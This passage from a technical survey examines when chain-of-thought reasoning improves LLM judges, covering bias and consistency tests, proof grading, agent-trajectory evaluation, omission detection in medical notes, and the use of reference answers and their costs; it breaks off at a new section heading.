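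Jayarao and colleagues tested the 4B model with several other changes that should have no effect on the verdict. In one test, they told it that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. In others, they named a response's author as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", assigned an author to a demographic group, or added an irrelevant sentence about an assistant that volunteers at an animal shelter. For the length test, another model made the worse response longer. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same, averaged over the categories tested:

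| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer version of the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The irrelevant sentence is a baseline for the other inserted cues. In the mode without thinking, it changed 10.8% of the verdicts, while the claimed majority changed 13.4%. So most of the apparent bandwagon effect may be general instability, in which almost any change to the prompt changes some close decisions. Some of the changes are also variation between runs, since both modes sampled their output somewhat randomly.

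Thinking made verdicts more stable on average, but when the prompt named an author, stability fell slightly on Chat (from 97.7% to 96.9%) and on Chat Hard (from 85.7% to 83.7%). On Chat Hard, lengthening the worse response changed 41% of the verdicts without thinking and still changed 28% with it.

Thinking probably makes verdicts more stable partly because it makes them more accurate. A judge that finds the error in a proof has a reason for its verdict that doesn't depend on the order of the responses. On Chat, where thinking barely changed accuracy, 95.25% of verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped, both with and without thinking.

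### Current models

The Qwen3 models are small and more than a year old. Subramanian tested newer models, comparing the fourteen decision models with four main generative judges on established benchmarks under the same grading rules. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning and at medium effort. Subramanian added the small model Qwen3.5-4B, with and without thinking, as a control.

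This design gives a cleaner comparison than the two Qwen3 studies, because the generative judges had to return only a verdict and a probability. On JudgeBench and LLMBar, the main judges saw each pair in both orders, and Subramanian averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. On RewardBench 2, these judges chose the best of four responses. The samples contained 350 JudgeBench pairs, all 419 LLMBar pairs and 300 RewardBench 2 items.

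| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, medium effort | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors, or about 30 wrong verdicts in 350. On RewardBench 2, it corrected a net 15 items in 300. The gain on LLMBar was only seven or eight pairs in 419, which could easily be chance, especially as Subramanian ran each judge only once. The results for the two Claude models don't measure what thinking adds, because each model ran in only one mode.

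The benefit of reasoning may first rise and then fall as models improve. On Chat Hard, reasoning added 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 14 for Qwen3-1.7B and 19 for Qwen3-4B. On LLMBar, which supplies most of Chat Hard's pairs, it added 17 points for Qwen3.5-4B but only 2 for GPT-5.6. The smallest model probably can't reason well enough to benefit, while GPT-5.6 already gets most of the pairs right without reasoning. These results come from two studies that used different prompts and scoring, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also depends on the task, since GPT-5.6 still gained almost 9 points on JudgeBench.

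### Size or reasoning?

Small decision models do poorly on JudgeBench. Kev-4B, built on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, got 66.6% of the pairs right. Its small size or its inability to reason could explain this score. Qwen3.5-4B is the same size but can run with or without thinking. It scored 65.6% without thinking and 84.0% with it. Subramanian concludes that the small model's deficit comes mainly from the lack of reasoning.

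The thinking version achieved this even though it saw each pair in only one order and so got no benefit from averaging over both orders. It was also limited to 4,000 thinking tokens. Depending on the benchmark, it reached that limit on 26–63% of the items and had to answer immediately. A larger budget might have raised its scores further.

Size and training also matter. DReX-Max, a decision model with 27 billion parameters, scored 83.7% on JudgeBench without writing any text, and GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning. Both are about level with the 4B model with reasoning. So on this benchmark, a small model that reasons can match a larger or better-trained one that doesn't. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored about 9 points higher than all three.

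Thinking can make even a small model too slow to be practical. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with thinking on, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

### Consistency without an explanation

Feng and colleagues tested how models judge when they are not allowed to explain themselves. Their test has no answer key and measures only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. Thirteen models judged every pair in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality.

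The main prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a second prompt allowed only the verdict. These are the shares of pairs on which the two orders gave contradictory verdicts, first with an explanation and then without:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
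| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% → 19.1% | 41.5% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |

On the easy set, ten of the thirteen models became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard set, the results were split. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend on the explanation, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The largest losses all came from weaker models, which supports this conclusion. But capability doesn't explain every result. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, became more consistent without an explanation, and Qwen3-4B barely changed.

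The strongest models may also have lost less reasoning than the weaker ones, because the second prompt prohibited only a visible explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are thinking models and could still reason before replying, so their stable results are weak evidence of how well models judge without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's result is better evidence, because the model has no thinking mode and still became more consistent.

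Across the thirteen models, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2 questions, so it is a fair guide to which model judges better, even though a judge can prefer the wrong response in both orders. It is less certain that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Some of the hard pairs may have no clear winner. Feng and colleagues gave a sample of the pairs to graduate students, with a different student judging each order of the two answers, and the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. These figures include disagreement between people, so they aren't directly comparable with those of a single model.

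### When reasoning makes the choice worse

Zhang and colleagues examined individual verdicts and found that reasoning can hurt when a judge widens the question and brings in irrelevant considerations. Their example is a JudgeBench pair on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Response B listed options D, G and I as correct but gave D as its final answer. Without reasoning, the judge correctly chose B. With reasoning, it took the question to be about using a 128 Hz tuning fork and concluded that the answer had to be option I. It then criticized B for choosing D and picked response A.

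This looks at least as much like a gap in medical knowledge as a problem of scope. The judge lacked the correct answer, and longer reasoning produced a more elaborate argument for the wrong one. That may be why reasoning helps little on knowledge questions.

The verdict without reasoning was not well founded either, since the judge preferred B partly because it was more detailed. Another pair from the same analysis involved counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The total is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 and 49 contributes an extra factor. Without reasoning, the judge chose a solution that miscounted the contribution of 49, because it was more detailed. With reasoning, it worked out the total and chose the correct solution. So the judge's verdict without reasoning on the tuning fork may have been right by luck, and the tuning fork example is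 weak evidence that reasoning caused the wrong verdict.

An early mistake in a written argument can also carry through to the verdict. Feng and colleagues had several copies of a model play different roles, such as critic and scientist, and debate each pair of answers before deciding. With Qwen3-4B, debating instead of judging directly raised the share of contradictory verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. With Qwen3-30B, debate made the verdicts less consistent on the easy set but more consistent on the hard set.

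In one transcript, the first speaker said there was no evidence linking the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two speakers accepted this false claim and added their own arguments, and the group chose the wrong response. A single model that reasons at length could also accept an early false claim and build on it, but the debate experiment didn't test this.

When the pairs are hard, thinking corrects many more verdicts than it spoils. On Chat Hard, 22.5% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts were right only with thinking, and 4.0% were right only without it. On ordinary Chat, the figures were much closer, at 2.7% and 1.8%.

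## Which judgments need reasoning, and why?

Reasoning helps a judge most when the verdict depends on something the judge has to work out, such as the value of a sum or the output of a program. When the text already shows the deciding fact, reasoning mostly adds computation. This explanation fits the results so far, including the large gains on mathematics and code and the small ones on ordinary chat. Studies of proofs, computer-using agents and incomplete medical notes are harder tests of the explanation, and they support it with one important limit. A judge can only work out what follows from its prompt and what it already knows. If the verdict depends on anything else, more reasoning may not help, and it has sometimes made verdicts worse.

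### A fixed number of steps per token

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer builds on the results of the one below, so a model with 80 layers can do at most 80 rounds of computation in sequence before producing the token. Within a layer, it can do many computations at once, such as comparing every word of a response with every word of a reference answer. A verdict given without reasoning can therefore be accurate even on a long text, as long as the comparisons don't depend on one another's results.

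Suppose a judge has to decide whether a program prints 7. The program sets x to 3, changes it 200 times, and prints the result. Each change depends on the current value of x. The final value doesn't appear in the code, and the straightforward way to find it is to compute the changes in order. A judge that writes down x after each change gets a fresh pass through all its layers for every value it writes. Theorists have proved, for idealised models and under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that a single pass can't solve some problems of this kind once they are long enough, but that enough written steps make them solvable. Some long calculations don't need written steps. For example, if each change adds 2, a model that can multiply can calculate 3 + 200 × 2 directly.

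Experiments that prevent written reasoning show the same contrast. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, forcing models to begin with the answer reduced accuracy far more on open-ended mathematics than on yes/no questions, and Jev fell behind GPT-6 when it had to trace a program but not when the bug was visible. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence, because the models it compares also differ in size and training. In choosing among candidate programs, a model that only outputs scores did worse than random choice (68.7% against 76.0%), while two judges that reason first reached 83.2% and 84.7%.

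### One large choice or several small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the benefit of reasoning differently, by counting the answers a model has to choose between. In their analysis, the expected error of a direct answer is

$$E_{\text{direct}} = c\,N^{2/d}\,D^{-1/d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of plausible answers, $D$ is the number of training examples, $c$ is a constant, and $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways the model's internal representation of a prompt can vary. Error grows with $N$ because there are fewer training examples of each answer, and because prompts that call for different answers lie closer together and are easier to confuse.

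A model that reasons makes a series of smaller choices. If step $k$ offers $m_k$ options, and the options multiply up to the same $N$ answers, the errors of the steps add up to at most

$$E_{\text{reason}} \le c\,D^{-1/d} \sum_k m_k^{2/d}$$

So the error from answering directly depends on the product of the number of options at each step, while the error with reasoning depends on their sum. When $d = 2$, the exponent is 1. For a question with 1,000 possible answers, the direct error is then proportional to 1,000, but reasoning in three steps with ten options each gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With only four possible answers, two steps with two options each give 2 + 2 = 4, which is no better than answering directly.

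Reasoning can also go on too long, because each step can introduce an error. The best number of steps in this analysis is $(2/d)\ln N$, or about seven for the question with 1,000 answers. The formula implies that more capable models need fewer steps, because their internal representations capture more of the relevant dimensions.

Nadgir and colleagues checked this on mathematics benchmarks by using different prompts to vary how long two models reasoned. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, though the hardest competition problems had no clear best length, and the researchers don't treat the result as proof that a best length exists. They also measured Qwen3-32B's confidence in its next token. On school mathematics problems, its confidence was far higher at each step of a worked solution than when it had to answer immediately, when it was about as low as for the next word of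 ordinary English text.

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench, although this theory, applied literally to judges, predicts that it should never help with a choice between "A" and "B", where $N = 2$. One of the paper's experiments suggests an explanation. The researchers sorted images of 100 kinds of object into a smaller number of groups and trained a model to name the group. Having fewer groups made the task easier when each group contained similar objects, but when the groups were formed at random, the error stayed roughly the same however few there were.

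The label "correct" is probably more like a random group. Correct answers to two different problems may have nothing in common except that they are correct, so a judge can't learn what correct answers look like. On a hard problem, it may have to pick the right answer from all the plausible ones before it can give a verdict. If so, the number of possibilities it must rule out matters far more than the number of permitted verdicts. This extrapolates from the work of Nadgir and colleagues, who don't discuss judges and who limit their theory to tasks such as logic, mathematics and code, where a model can tell which next steps are plausible.

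### Grading proofs with a solution to hand

Checking a proof takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so reasoning should help. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using Olympiad proofs that human experts had graded from 0 to 7. Each judge read the problem, a correct solution and the proof, then gave a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof passed if it scored at least 6, and the main measure was how often the judge and the human agreed on whether it passed.

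For GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model, agreement with the humans rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. The 72% is only slightly above the 68.5% that a rule failing every proof would have reached on that sample, calculated from the paper's counts. The gain is too large to be noise, since repeated runs of the same judge on another sample typically varied by about 2 points.

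More reasoning did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the humans. It agreed with them on 84.0% of proofs at both its default setting, which used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and its high setting, which used about 10,400. Ten decisions changed between the two settings, but the changes cancelled out. The cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. That may be true, but the two tests also covered different ranges of reasoning effort. GPT-OSS went from very little reasoning to a lot, and Gemini went from a moderate amount to a lot. Both results would also fit a single pattern in which most of the benefit comes from the first couple of thousand tokens. Neither model ran with reasoning off, so Gemini's result doesn't show that a direct verdict would have been as good.

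Reasoning helped GPT-OSS even when it was given a correct solution, because a valid proof can take a completely different route from the reference solution. The judge still has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it. Reasoning effort barely affected the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave a correct final answer, since they only had to check whether the answers matched.

Some of the remaining disagreements have more to do with grading rules and the scoring scale than with missed errors. GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 proofs on which the human and a panel of three cheap judges had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and the panel on 18, and its explanations often relied on a technical judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The judges were also not allowed to give a score of 4 or 5, which the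 human gave to 32 of the 45 proofs that the human failed and the whole panel passed.

Raising a cheap model's reasoning effort is worth trying before paying for an expensive model to grade proofs. At its highest effort, GPT-OSS graded about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.162 for Opus.

### Following an agent's work

AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing can leave a record of hundreds of screenshots. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) collected such records for 305 tasks and split each task into about nine subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. Human annotators labelled every step. A judge received the whole record in one request and answered four questions about each step: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it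 completed the subgoal.

The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest, at six levels of reasoning effort including none. These are macro-F1 scores for Sol at four of the levels, with the scores of a second human for comparison:

| Question | None | Low | Medium | Maximum | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 94.5 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
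| Feasible? | 67.5 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress? | 69.5 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed? | 67.8 | 86.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 74.8 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 95.4 |

Reasoning helped least with identifying which subgoal the agent was working on, which a judge can often see from the current screenshot. It helped most with deciding whether the agent had completed the subgoal, which can depend on what happened many steps earlier. Sol's gain of 26.5 points on completion overstates the effect. With reasoning off, Sol scored far below the smaller Terra (82.8) and Luna (81.2) for unexplained reasons, and some of its gain only closed that gap. Terra and Luna each gained about 12 points between no reasoning and maximum effort.

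Models sometimes judged worse with a little reasoning than with none. Terra averaged 77.2 with reasoning off, 75.6 at low effort and 77.1 at high effort, and it did clearly better than with reasoning off only at the two highest settings. Luna also dropped slightly, from 71.0 with reasoning off to 70.6 at low effort. Most of the decline was on the progress question, where all three models lost between 4 and 7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small budget may cut the model's reasoning short, whereas a model with reasoning off relies on its internal computation and has no reasoning to interrupt.

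The judges may also have done so well without reasoning because they still wrote about 2,000 tokens of labels per task, and each new label could draw on the earlier ones. For example, a judge that has just written that the agent completed subgoal 3 can use that label when it judges the next step. A judge giving a single verdict on the whole record would have no earlier labels to use. Small differences between the effort levels also deserve some caution, because the researchers scored each question only on steps where the judge had answered the previous question correctly, so the set of scored steps varies between levels.

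Reasoning most clearly made verdicts worse on feasibility. Humans marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. Terra's score also fell, from 65.2 to 62.0, while Luna's was 58.9 both without reasoning and at maximum effort.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. But two people who labelled the same steps independently reached a kappa of 0.847, so subjectivity can't explain most of a 30-point gap between Sol and a human. The annotators had passed a test of Linux skills and may have known what the software could do. A judge that doesn't know this can't find it in the screenshots, and the longer it reasons, the more ways it may think of for the subgoal to still be possible.

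Reasoning adds relatively little to the cost when the input is this long. Each task took about 145,000 input tokens, and going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised Sol's total cost by 32%, from $189 to $250.

### Noticing what is missing

A judge can't point to a fact that a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They made copies of accurate notes with one error each, removing a fact, such as an allergy, from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. The judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored one note at a time. The researchers measured how often the flawed copy scored lower than the accurate note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

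Eight versions of the judge, all with reasoning off, differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it judged once or eight times. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. None was usable for judging a single note. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

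To catch either kind of error, the judge has to compare the note with the transcript, and it had both in its prompt. If the note contains a false statement, the judge can look for support for that statement in the transcript. To find an omission, it has to go through the transcript, decide which facts belong in the note and look for each of them, because the question "is anything missing?" doesn't specify a fact to check.

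People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers then gave several prompts a reasoning budget, using 131 of the omission pairs. The table shows how often the flawed copy scored lower:

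| Prompt | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A detailed prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Mark each fact on a ready-made list as present or absent | 0.786 | – |

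Reasoning raised the plain prompt's score by about 0.10 and barely changed the detailed prompt's. It helped most with the fourth prompt, which came from an automated search that repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the best-scoring versions, all with reasoning off. The resulting prompt included a sensible instruction to list the facts first, but the judge had no room to write the list, so the prompt looked useless. The same prompt worked once the judge could write the list. A developer who tests prompts only with reasoning off could therefore discard a good one.

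The best result, in the last row, came from a judge with reasoning off. One model call extracted about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then decided whether each fact was present in the note. The list of facts is itself an intermediate step, so the result doesn't show that omissions are easy to find without such steps. It does show that the form of the steps can matter more than the amount of reasoning. Giving the judge a list but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement over the plain prompt. The rest came from replacing one open question with dozens of yes/no questions.

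The researchers built their test in much the same way as the fact-checking method works, by listing the facts in each transcript, which may have given the method an advantage. In response, Fox and colleagues point to a cruder method with separately written prompts, which used the judge model itself to extract the facts and scored 0.801 on the same pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which a fuller version of the fact-checking method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict and sided with the fact-checking method every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was one of the authors.

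Averaging the separate verdicts works badly for judging the whole note, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In the fuller version, a model had graded how serious each fact was, so the researchers could flag any note that lacked a critical fact. This caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for averaging at the same rate of false alarms.

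Even the best methods miss most omissions. On the full set, the fourth prompt with reasoning caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The rule about critical facts caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Reasoning did not help when the researchers had deleted a fact from its main place but it still appeared under another heading. Scores for these cases stayed between 0.495 and 0.546, presumably because a judge that looks for the fact finds the second mention.

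### Choosing between two research proposals

Some choices between two options remain hard even for the strongest models at their highest reasoning effort. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, a single researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

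At maximum effort, the models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would reach 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The rise is weak evidence, because on 92 pairs a judge that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. Every other model scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the scores even less certain.

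The models made some familiar mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probabilities they gave by up to 25 points. They also gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

But there is also less to work out by reasoning. Whether a proposal is good depends partly on how its experiments would turn out, which nobody can deduce from a page of text, and on how much weight a reader gives to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers discussing the proposals and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave and 21% to different priorities. Another 17% came from misreading by one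 of the researchers, and more careful reading could have resolved those.

The human labels are therefore much less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when the researcher was strongly confident, and the 77% figure also required a clear gap between the scores. That last figure is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from two different people.

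A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models reasoned briefly and couldn't search the web. Looking up earlier work could plausibly help both, since 9% of the disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about a relevant study. More reasoning alone would not supply that information.

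*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark. Fourteen models, many of them at high reasoning effort, averaged 50.9% and 50.8% on two sets of choices about how to proceed in a research project. On engineering choices, they averaged 58.1% on one set and 35.9% on the other, so how the researchers constructed the questions made a large difference.

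## Can reference answers, rubrics and checklists replace reasoning?

A reference answer can replace a judge's reasoning when a question has one correct answer and someone has already worked it out. Given references from a reasoning model, cheap decision models judged about as accurately as the reasoning model did when it judged the responses itself. Rubrics, checklists and worked examples usually help less. With all these aids, a person or a stronger model is meant to do the reasoning once, in advance, so that the judge only has to compare or check. That reasoning still has to be good, because a judge with a wrong reference will often reject correct answers.

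### Solving the problem once

Suppose a developer samples sixteen answers to a physics problem and wants to pick a correct one. A reasoning judge that rates them one at a time may solve the problem sixteen times. Solving it once and having a fast judge check which answers agree with the solution takes less compute.

Subramanian tested reference answers with all fourteen decision models. GPT-5.6, at medium reasoning effort, solved each problem and wrote a reference, which was either the final answer or a summary of one to three sentences. The decision model then read one response at a time and returned the probability that the response's final answer agreed with the reference. The response with the highest probability was selected.

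The best-of-16 test used 180 mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, on which a random pick would be correct about 41% of the time. When they had no reference answer, the decision models used a checklist for the best-of-16 test and chose directly between A and B for JudgeBench.

| Judge | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, reference | Best of 16, no reference | Best of 16, reference |
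|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 72.8% | 90.6% |
| Jev | 82.3% | 91.4% | 72.8% | 90.8% |
| pplx-flash | 70.0% | 91.4% | 66.0% | 89.4% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | 74.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6, medium effort | 93.1% | – | 91.2% | – |

Eleven of the fourteen decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench when given a reference answer. On best-of-16, all fourteen scored between 87.2% and 92.8%, and none differed significantly from GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

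The reference also removed most of the differences between the decision models. Their JudgeBench scores were spread over 18 points without it, but eleven of them were within about 3 points of each other with it. Even a small model can check whether two answers match, so accuracy depends mainly on how often the reference is right. This is probably why so many scores were close to those of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, which wrote the references.

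A small judge given a reference that another model wrote with reasoning did about as well as a small judge that reasoned for itself. Kev-4B scored 88.0% on JudgeBench with a reference, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with its own reasoning, but the difference was not significant. Subramanian did not test references that GPT-5.6 wrote without reasoning, so the study can't show how much reasoning a good reference requires.

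### The saving depends on how many responses share a reference

For each prompt, judging sixteen responses cost $0.0051 with one reference and sixteen Jev calls, and $0.0827 with sixteen reasoning judgments by GPT-5.6. The reference-guided procedure was about sixteen times cheaper because its total cost was close to that of one reasoning judgment (about $0.0052), and there were sixteen responses to judge.

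In general, if a reference costs $R$, a cheap check costs $c$ and a reasoning judgment of one response costs $g$, then for $n$ responses

$$\frac{\text{cost with a reference}}{\text{cost of reasoning judgments}} = \frac{R + nc}{ng}$$

Since $c$ is tiny, the ratio is close to $R/(ng)$, which falls as $n$ grows.

Most of the saving disappears when there are only two responses. A reasoning judge can also read both in one call, so it works through the problem only once. Judging 1,000 JudgeBench pairs using Kev-4B (at Jev's price) with reference answers cost $4.47, almost all of it for the references. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 for the same pairs and was about 5 points more accurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 cost $3.29, less than the references alone, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of Kev-4B with references.

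References are therefore worth producing when many responses answer the same question, as in best-of-16 selection or a benchmark that a team runs on every new model version. If the benchmark already has an answer key, $R$ is zero.

### When there is no single right answer

On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, references lowered the scores of several strong decision models. DReX-Max fell from 87.0% to 81.8%, d1-ultra from 86.7% to 79.1%, and Jev from 81.7% to 75.4%. Kev-4B's scores by category suggest why:

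| Category | Plain choice | Checklist | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45% | 73% | 80% |
| Factual accuracy | 47% | 62% | 67% |
| Safety | 57% | 78% | 95% |
| Precise instructions | 45% | 50% | 28% |
| Staying on topic | 93% | 92% | 70% |

A request for a story without the letter "e" has no final answer to match, so checking whether a response agrees with the reference hardly helps the judge. Kev-4B scored 28% on precise instructions, barely better than picking at random. The gain on safety is large probably because the reference shows whether GPT-5.6 would refuse the request, much as the Safety rubrics of Jayarao and colleagues did.

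Code has a similar problem. With a reference, Kev-4B scored between 86% and 93% on JudgeBench's mathematics, reasoning and knowledge pairs, but 79% on the programming pairs. A short summary of a correct program may fit both candidates even when only one runs correctly.

A good reference can make a judge less accurate when the judge already has better evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries. They varied whether it also saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.

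| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged sentences the article supported, because the reference summary didn't mention them. They suggest it relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

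Incomplete references cause the same kind of error in question answering. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a judge using references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge tended to reject correct answers to Korean legal questions when they were more detailed than a terse official answer. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is weaker evidence of an error. A team could accept the matches and send only the mismatches to a judge that can look up facts.

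### What happens when the reference is wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. In one, an arithmetic error gave a triangle an area of 0 instead of 3.

They then tested five judges on responses to corrected MT-Bench questions and to 160 new questions about business and finance. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, they compared several types of reference:

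| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
| Correct answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none, mainly because they rejected correct responses. An unrelated reference did not cause this harm. The difference between the top two rows was not significant, so it may be enough for a model to write the references and a person to check them.

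The judges in this study reasoned before every verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five attempts. References still helped a great deal, especially on questions that the judge could not answer itself. These are GPT-4o's kappas when it chose the more correct of two responses:

| Reference | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
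| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Using GPT-4o's own answer as a reference helped only when that answer was right. The kappas in the last column are uncertain by up to 0.17, so it isn't clear that its own wrong answer was worse than no reference. But *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges got worse when they used their own wrong answers as references. A reference from a person can therefore save the judge some reasoning and also supply an answer the judge would not have reached.

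Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with model-written references. This was true when the judges graded one response at a time. Qwen2.5-7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, and GPT-4o with its own references had 0.52. When the judges compared pairs of responses, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

### Judges that ignore the reference

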